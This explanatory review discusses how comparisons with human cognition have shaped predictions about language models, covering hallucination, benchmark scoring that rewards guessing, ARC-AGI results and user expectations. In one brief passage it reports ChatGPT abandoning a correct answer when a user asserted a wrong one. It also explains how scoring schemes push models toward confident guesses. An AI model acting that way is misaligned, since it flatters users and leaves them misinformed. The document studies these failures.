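In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues started from how models are trained instead of from human psychology. They predicted that a model would do better when a task is common and when the right answer is probable text, even if probability has nothing to do with the task.

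In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with less common shifts.

In 2024 the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better overall, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both models are now old, but current ones still show traces of the effect. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

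This account overlaps with the comparison with habit, but it covers more cases. A habit causes trouble when a familiar response competes with the right one, as in the car wash question or the bat-and-ball puzzle. McCoy and colleagues would also expect trouble when no wrong answer is tempting and the right one is merely unusual. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying how common the right answer is while making sure no familiar wrong answer fits the question. The remedies also differ. A reminder might help against a habit, but for the cipher it would be safer to have the model write a short program, which works equally well on improbable sentences.

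### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

Language models sometimes cite books and papers that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he completed in 2001 at Carnegie Mellon University. ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong title and year. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another title from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound like those of real dissertations in the field.

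Such a falsehood is usually called a **hallucination**. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, and a model that invents a source similarly presents something nonexistent as real. The word fits best when a model misdescribes its input, for example when its summary of a document includes a claim the document doesn't make. It fits an invented dissertation poorly, because the model had no dissertation to misperceive. Kalai and colleagues use the term but point out that the human experience is fundamentally different.

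If a model makes a mistake because it misperceives its sources, it makes sense to improve how it reads them. A simple test is to put the correct reference into the context and ask again. If the model then copies it accurately, it can read the reference, and the earlier mistake had some other cause.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer the neurological term **confabulation**. Some patients with memory damage fill the gaps with false memories that they sincerely believe. The invented dissertations look like this kind of gap-filling, since the chatbots got the general field right and made up the details. One objection is that the patients' memory is damaged, whereas a model that invents a title is working normally.

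On this diagnosis, a model needs a way to look things up and a way to detect when it lacks an answer. The test for a missing answer is to ask the same question several times. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. If it had learned a wrong date from its training text, it would probably have repeated that date. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a method that detects confabulations by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) used a similar test for references, repeatedly asking a model who wrote a work it had cited. The names tended to change if the work was invented.

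The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave **bullshit** a technical meaning in his essay *On Bullshit*. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that language models produce bullshit in this sense. A model produces plausible text in the same way whether the result is true or false, so words like "hallucination" wrongly suggest that it normally tries to tell the truth and occasionally malfunctions. They call this "soft" bullshit, which doesn't require the speaker to intend to deceive people about what they are doing.

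This diagnosis suggests changing what training rewards, and checking a model's claims against other sources even when nothing seems wrong. The main evidence against the diagnosis is that models have some information about whether they are likely to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models could judge their own answers fairly well. We could test whether models use this information by offering them points for correct answers and taking points away for wrong ones. A model that ignored the truth completely would guess as often on questions it was likely to get wrong as on other questions. But a model that learned to hold back might do so only to gain points, so the test can show that it uses information about the truth without showing that it cares about the truth.

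Another explanation, from dual-process theory, is that a model invents an answer when it responds fast and doesn't check the response. Bellini-Leite (2024), in *Dual Process Theory for Large Language Models*, reviews methods such as chain of thought as ways to imitate the missing slow thinking. These methods might help a model notice that a title is suspicious, but they can't help it recall a title it never learned. So if reasoning made a model admit ignorance more often but didn't make it name more real works, that would suggest that the model both lacked the knowledge and had failed to check its answer.

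### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain why language models make false statements without using any of these comparisons. Their argument has one part about pretraining and another about what happens afterwards.

In the first part, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Suppose we mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can sort them if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

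rate of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration error

The second term is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The calibration error is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often such statements occur in the training text. It should also be small after pretraining, since otherwise a simple adjustment to the probabilities could still reduce the loss. If a model can sort true statements about obscure people's birthdays from false ones no better than a coin toss, its sorting error is one half, and nearly all the birthdays it states for them will be false.

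How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthdays should be ones the model has never read. The model has learned that a mention of a birthday usually comes with a date, so it supplies one. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model will get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training text is true.

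The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. It also doesn't rule out a system that never invents anything, such as one that answers only from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a system would be a poor model of ordinary text, but post-training could in principle make a language model behave more like it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues with a more pessimistic conclusion, that no language model can be free of errors on every possible input.

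In the second part of their argument, Kalai and colleagues explain that post-training hasn't solved the problem because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, but it can't score by admitting it doesn't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams, though the argument doesn't depend on this analogy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident ones, which also rewards guessing.

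Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model has to be before it answers, and take away points for mistakes. If the required confidence is t and the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence would lose one point on average by answering, and one with 95% confidence would gain half a point. "I don't know" scores zero, so answering gives a better expected score only when p is greater than t.

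Developers could use this proposal to test the account against the labels. They could train two copies of a model, one with ordinary scoring and one with penalties, and ask both for references to obscure works. If the incentives are the main cause, the second copy should invent far fewer references, even though it remembers no more than the first. If it keeps inventing them, the more likely explanation is that it can't tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and the developers would do better to work on that or give it a library catalogue to search.

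## How well have the analogies predicted what models can do?

We can treat a comparison with human cognition as a forecast. For example, if a language model resembles only human intuition, it should keep failing at problems that people need careful reasoning to solve. Several researchers made such forecasts between 2019 and 2024, and models have changed enough since then for us to check them.

### Two kinds of abstraction

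François Chollet, the AI researcher who likened deep learning to perception and intuition, thinks that all cognition combines two kinds of abstraction. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, call them value-centric and program-centric. Both involve comparing things and ignoring irrelevant details. Value-centric abstraction compares things by how close they are. For example, somebody who has seen many dogs recognises a new one because it is close to a typical dog. In program-centric abstraction, two things match only if they have exactly the same structure. For example, a programmer may notice that one piece of code adds up prices and another adds up distances in the same steps, and replace both with a single function.

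Chollet thinks transformers are very good at value-centric abstraction and poorly suited to the program-centric kind. A pupil who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length. According to Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums gets most new sums right but still makes occasional mistakes, because it estimates the answer from similar sums instead of following the exact procedure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is a good example of the approximation Chollet describes. The model stores an approximate count as a position on a curve, although a short program could count the characters exactly.

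Chollet inferred that a language model works like a database of small programs. In his account, training stores the programs, and a prompt retrieves one that roughly fits. A model's success on a problem should then depend on how familiar the problem is, and hardly at all on its difficulty. In October 2024 he said that a model "cannot adapt to the slightest amount of novelty" and that making models larger would not be enough to change this. GPT-4 had trouble with rare cipher shifts, which fitted his description, but o1's progress on rare versions of tasks fitted it less well.

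### From 0% to 100% on the ARC puzzles

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, to test how efficiently a system can learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as counting and shape, so memorising old puzzles should not help much. People find most of the puzzles easy.

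Chollet predicted that the winners of the first ARC competition, in 2020, would use program synthesis, which searches through combinations of simple operations for a program that fits all the examples. The winners did use it, and the best scored 19%, while GPT-3 scored 0%. In a comment quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that OpenAI's GPT models took another four years to reach 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Two months earlier, Knoop and Chollet had said that no existing approach could beat the test. After o3's result, Chollet wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

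Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to combine several concepts, and The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that o3 solved only 1% or 2% of it. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both earlier versions as effectively saturated, largely because of software that developers had built around the models. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games with no stated rules or goal, and a system scores well only if it finishes them in about as few actions as people need.

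The table adds ARC-AGI-3 figures from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The competition results and December 2026 scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they tend to lag behind the best commercial systems.

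| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
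| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its earlier reasoning kept |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its earlier reasoning kept |

### Did developers add what Chollet said was missing?

Chollet was right that larger models alone would make little progress. GPT-4.5 was far larger than its predecessors but scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. He attributes the later gains to what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its own state while it works on a problem instead of only retrieving what it stored in training. It might search for a program or write a chain of thought.

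An early example supports this explanation. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's examples, which raised the score to 43%. Each time the number of programs doubled, the score rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. Knoop and Chollet calculated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, whereas a person considers only a few possible rules.

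The explanation is less convincing for o3. Chollet, whom Willison also quoted on this, said that o3 searches through "natural language programs", meaning chains of thought that describe the steps of a solution. He said the language model guides this search. But Knoop and Chollet had originally asked for a search over exact operations from a programming language, an approach they called an entirely separate branch of computer science. In o3, a neural network writes the steps as ordinary text. OpenAI had not published how o3 works, so Chollet inferred the search from the model's behaviour and cost. If every long chain of thought counts as program search, no success by a reasoning model could contradict the claim that models need program search.

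Systems with published designs give better evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write programs to transform the grids and test them in separate workspaces, while another component inspects and revises their solutions. This design is close to what Chollet recommended, except that a language model proposes the programs. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices rather than any single part.

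In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a symbolic program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the best neural system from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which they present as evidence that the two approaches work better together. However, Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same test's public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also describes networks with 7 million weights and no pretraining that performed competitively by adjusting their weights to improve their answers step by step. So adapting to each puzzle seems to matter, but a system can apparently do this without searching through explicit programs.

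The ARC-AGI-3 games show how hard it can be to tell which part was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues gave it software that made it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. With the same weights, its score rose to 95.35%. Part of this gain came from rerunning the weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result, but that can hardly explain most of it. The improvement looks like strong support for Chollet's view that models need programs.

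But OpenAI tripled the same model's score with no such software, by enabling two settings. The official test had discarded the model's reasoning between moves, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), while the new settings preserved it and compressed long histories. The model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, reached 99.9% with a similar setup. Much of the original failure therefore came from losing earlier work, which limited the model's performance but is weak evidence of which kinds of abstraction a model can manage.

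When Astra could carry forward only notes of its choosing, it developed its own symbolic shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. No programmer had supplied this notation or a separate symbolic system to interpret it. Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning switched off but the record of the game preserved. Slow thinking between moves was apparently not essential, although the record of earlier moves may have served as a notebook.

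Before the test's launch, its organisers wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models finished. They had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers now think that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

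Chollet's claim about familiarity is harder to judge. *ARC Prize 2025* still held that models reason well only where their training covers the relevant knowledge. A few months later, models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed to confirm this. The later scores near 100% do not refute it, because developers may have trained their models on similar games by then. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that companies were already tuning their systems to earlier versions of the test, and o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. To test the claim, its supporters would have to identify unfamiliar problems before a model solves them.

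### Plans to add a System 2

Chollet compares his two kinds of abstraction to fast and slow thinking, though he calls this a metaphor. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar comparison in his 2019 talk *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. Bengio argued that neural networks had become good at intuitive tasks such as recognising images, and that researchers should now teach them to reason in deliberate steps. He wanted networks that could recombine familiar concepts in new situations, learn about causes, and use attention to select a few concepts at a time. He hoped to do this by extending neural networks rather than returning to the hand-written rules of earlier AI.

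Reasoning models broadly fit Bengio's forecast. Developers trained networks to work through problems in steps, and the networks became much better at mathematics and programming. But the method was simpler than the one he outlined. The steps are mostly ordinary text, and training rewards text that leads to a correct answer.

Other researchers thought that a network would need a separate symbolic system. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) argues that language models resemble human intuition because both work by association and similarity, learn statistical patterns from long experience and often fail to follow strict rules. He proposes combining language models with Clarion, his model of the mind, in which each part has a neural level for implicit processes and a symbolic level for explicit ones.

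Sun is careful about what networks might do. He recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would never beat the best chess players because computers lacked intuition, but IBM's Deep Blue later won by calculating. Language models might likewise make up for a missing ability through size. Even then, Sun says he would keep the symbolic part separate because people can inspect and control it more easily. That is a recommendation about design, so no improvement in models' reasoning could show it to be wrong.

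In *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, Gronchi and Perini (2024) use psychology to suggest how a neural network and a symbolic system might work together. In a serial design, the network answers first and the symbolic system steps in when needed. In a parallel design, both work on the problem and their answers are combined. To show why a network needs help, they asked ChatGPT how often the digit 9 appears in the numbers from 1 to 100. It correctly said 20, but when they told it the answer was 19, it agreed. They take this as a sign that a system built on probabilities can't treat a conclusion as final. The change of answer could equally come from a habit of agreeing with users, which post-training might encourage or discourage, so the example doesn't establish a lack of logic as the cause.

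Gronchi and Perini also raise an objection to their own proposal. Some psychologists think that intuition can produce logical answers, and some networks solve mathematical problems without any symbolic part. If a network can do this reliably, the symbolic part may not be needed. Two years later, it seems useful but often unnecessary. Frieder's agents depend on running programs to check their ideas, whereas Astra cleared nearly all the games without being able to run programs.

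### Knowing a language and using it to think

Neuroscience suggested a different forecast. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, which includes reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The distinction draws on brain imaging of the kind Fedorenko and colleagues cite, and on cases of people who have lost most of their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic.

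Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues argued that models had nearly mastered the formal side of language but remained unreliable on the functional side. They expected further progress to require specialised training or connections to other systems, because training to predict text does not always reward good reasoning. The small BabyLM models fit the claim about formal and functional skills, since they did better at grammar than at broader tests of understanding. Reasoning models fit the prediction about further progress, since their developers gave them specialised training and many can also run code.

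This forecast has held up better than most, partly because Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues identified what was missing without insisting on one way to supply it. They also suggested that human-like use of language might require separate mechanisms for language and thought, either built in or emerging during training. Test scores can't show whether a model has these separate mechanisms. Researchers would have to find parts of the model that, when switched off, impair reasoning but not grammar.

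### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether models can go beyond their training than puzzles that resemble earlier ones, because the training text can't contain the solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, although the model still scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. By December, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Faisal also mentions a proof by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids under an outside force.

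The organisers of ARC cite the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs as signs that leading models can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. Faisal reports that they think the proofs drew on finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring, the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the games understated what it could do. Its results with preserved reasoning also suggest that the score was too low.

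AI systems' results on the cycle double cover conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were proofs, which have to cover infinitely many cases. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples. Disproving a general claim takes only one case where it fails, so a system with good intuition and little ability to reason could propose many candidates and check them mechanically.

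Proofs are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that models only estimate answers from similar examples. Suppose a proof has 300 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole proof is correct is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. A model that regularly produces long, correct proofs must therefore either be far more accurate than this at each step or be able to find and repair its mistakes. In both cases it is doing something that Chollet's description of transformers in 2024 left little room for. His broader view, that such work needs some kind of adaptation to the problem, can survive.

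The proofs don't show that models can do without existing human knowledge. Lupyan and colleagues' comparison with cultural inheritance suggests that models can combine existing concepts in new ways but will have more trouble inventing new ones. The organisers of ARC now make a similar distinction. According to Faisal, they plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the "invention gap", their term for the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The prediction about invention will be fair only if the organisers say in advance what counts as a new idea. Otherwise, anyone can dismiss a success because the solution used older ideas, which is also true of nearly all human mathematics.

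### One result, three explanations

The comparison with human thinking can also change how people interpret a result they already have. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes

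2ᴺ − 1 moves

so 7 disks take 127 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary language models did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles and worse on puzzles of medium difficulty, while both failed completely on the hardest. The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but became shorter near the point of failure, even though the models had not used all their available tokens. The researchers concluded that the models' apparent thinking was largely an illusion.

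Alex Lawsen replied that many of the failures came from the test. Some puzzles had no solution, and limits on answer length prevented models from writing out thousands of moves. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models succeeded on versions of the Tower of Hanoi that they had supposedly failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later corrected some of the flaws and found that the flaws explained part of the collapse, though models still struggled as the puzzles became more complex.

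*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) accepts the pattern and interprets it as human-like. In a 1966 study, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty asked people to remember strings of digits. Their pupils widened, a sign of mental effort, as the strings grew longer, but narrowed again when there were too many digits to remember. People tend to stop trying when a task seems hopeless. On this reading, the shorter chains of thought are a sensible reduction in effort, and the model's reasoning is limited as human reasoning is.

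The two curves have a similar shape, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause. Pupils narrowed after about seven digits, and chains of thought shortened after about seven or eight disks. But remembering seven digits has little in common with listing 127 moves. Giving up also lets a person save energy for something else. That reason doesn't apply to a model, although its training might have taught it to stop when more writing rarely leads to a correct answer.

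*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* proposes that rest periods might restore a model's performance, as they do for people. This prediction is useful because the other accounts make it so unlikely. A model's weights stay the same during use, so a pause by itself should change nothing. Any benefit from a "rest" would have to come from a change to the context.

Other experiments could separate the remaining explanations. A researcher could show a model a position from the middle of a ten-disk puzzle and ask for only the next 20 moves. The model should succeed if the length of the full answer was the problem, but still make mistakes if it can't follow the procedure reliably. If it had stopped reasoning too early, telling it to continue should produce longer reasoning and better answers on the original puzzle. None of these results would show whether the model was "really" thinking unless those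 who call its thinking an illusion say what the model would have done differently if it had been.

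## How do comparisons with people change what users expect?

When people decide which tasks to give a language model, they are predicting what it can do. They have spent their lives judging what other people can do, and they tend to judge models in the same way. Researchers have measured how strong this tendency is and when it leads to wrong predictions.

### Guessing which problems ChatGPT can solve

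Someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can almost certainly add two small numbers. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect the same of ChatGPT. They call this expectation human projection: the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for a model. They write it as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the model

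where λ is 1 for someone who judges the model entirely by human standards and 0 for someone who knows exactly what the model finds hard.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 solved 82% of the problems, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard the problem was for people. The researchers then paid 911 people to solve ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person.

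| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that a person succeeded | about 85% | about 30% |
| Estimated chance that ChatGPT succeeded | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success rate | about 80% | about 80% |

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But they were too confident about the easy problems and not confident enough about the hard ones. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 points for a person.

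Participants seem to have judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a person who is good at mathematics. The smaller effect for ChatGPT might mean that they relied only partly on human difficulty, but the participants who were most optimistic about other people also reduced their estimates by only 3.5 points.

The researchers next showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to reconsider their estimate for a different, hard problem. A correct answer to a hard problem raised their confidence about 13 points more than a correct answer to an easy one when the two problems differed in difficulty by 80 points. A wrong answer to an easy problem lowered their confidence more than a wrong answer to a hard one, though this difference was smaller. These inferences would be sensible about a person, but they were mistaken about ChatGPT-3.5 because how hard people found a problem did not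 predict whether the model would solve it.

People also project their own preferences onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants assumed an AI model would choose as they did, nearly as strongly as they assumed this of other people. However, their predictions about other people were much more accurate than their predictions about the AI.

### Giving the model too much to do

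Human projection can affect which tasks people give to a model even after they have seen it succeed and fail many times. Someone who sees a model beat people at hard problems and concludes that it is more able overall will also give it the easy problems, including any that people solve better.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system. After each choice, participants saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose whether a person or the AI should do ten more problems of each kind.

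| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do everything | 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1 |
| AI does only the easy problems | 6.6 + 2.3 = 8.9 |
| AI does only the hard problems | 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2 |

Half the participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the researchers called it a "black box" and avoided any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice (55%, compared with 73%).

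This comparison involved only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box description also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but it did not make them more likely to choose the best option. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. The benefit of a less human-like description may therefore depend on people knowing where humans struggle. The researchers also changed the name, picture and wording together, so it is unclear which change mattered.

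Giving the AI every problem was a fairly small mistake here, since it lost about one correct answer in 20 compared with the best choice. Refusing to use the AI would have lost more than four in 20. Human projection can also lead people to refuse the AI, if an early failure on an easy problem persuades them that it is useless.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real chatbot called Dewey, which answers questions on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

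The researchers found pairs of conversations in which users asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding was more like a person's. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, which is the more humanlike mistake, or a recommendation for baby food.

In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three helpful answers from the chatbot Dewey, then two useless ones based on either more reasonable or less reasonable misunderstandings. The less reasonable mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the more reasonable ones did. They also made people less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles (39% against 49%). Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the people who had seen the less reasonable mistakes used Dewey, compared with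 3.3% of the others. That is about 6 people against 15, so this difference is much less certain than the difference in trust.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in quality could not explain the gap in trust. But the participants had little else to base their judgments on, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call them irrational. Starting from what we know about people may be a reasonable way to learn about an unfamiliar system quickly, even if it leads to some wrong conclusions.

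In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raphaël Raux suggested that developers could account for users' reactions to mistakes when training models, because some mistakes damage trust more than others. This might keep people from abandoning a useful system. It could also make the remaining mistakes harder to notice, since a wrong answer that sounds reasonable is easier to believe.

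### When a better model gives worse results

A user who has seen a model answer one question has to guess which others it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that these guesses can make a more capable model less useful.

They imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The smaller one can do nothing else, while the larger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After trying the smaller model, the user gives it only the arithmetic questions. The user sees the larger model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, and gives it all the questions. With one point for each right answer, the results are as follows.

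| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Score if a mistake costs half a point | 100 | 150 |
| Score if a mistake costs nine points | 100 | −700 |

The larger model is at least as good on every question, yet it produces a worse result whenever the penalty for a mistake exceeds one point. Vafa and colleagues prove that some pattern of human choices can cause such a reversal for any two models like these, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof does not show how often people choose this way.

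To find out what people infer, the researchers drew on 16,347 questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change participants' estimates. Most people would infer little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from a right answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of these. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

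People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT could usually tell which pairs would change people's beliefs, and it expected a wrong answer to do so more often than a right one. Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions in place of human judgements to score eight models. The score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong:

score for a right answer = confidence

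score for a wrong answer = (1 − confidence) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is how confident a user must be before relying on the model. If t is 99%, one wrong answer counts as much as 99 right ones. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so a perfect score is 1. These are the results for four of the models.

| | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
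|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered no more than successes, but worst when mistakes mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident in the most capable models.

The figures support a narrower conclusion than the calculus example suggests. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in a model's wrong answers. GPT-4's score implies about 62% confidence, compared with 61% for Alpaca. Dividing by the highest possible total also largely removes GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes. So people would have been no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of a much weaker model, but the result does not show that relying on GPT-4 would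 have done more harm overall. Participants never gave a model any work, and they saw only one answer before revising their estimates.

### Do people's expectations fit newer models better?

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. The findings about people may still hold, but researchers need to remeasure the mismatch between what people expect of models and what models can do. Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions suggests that the mismatch has shrunk but not disappeared. A user who expects a leading model to answer one of these questions correctly will usually be right, but people and models still find different tasks hard.

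If a model rarely makes mistakes, users have fewer chances to learn where it makes them. Someone who has watched a model solve difficult mathematics has little reason to expect it to recommend walking to a car wash. Researchers can be misled in the same way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model may define a concept such as metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise examples of it.

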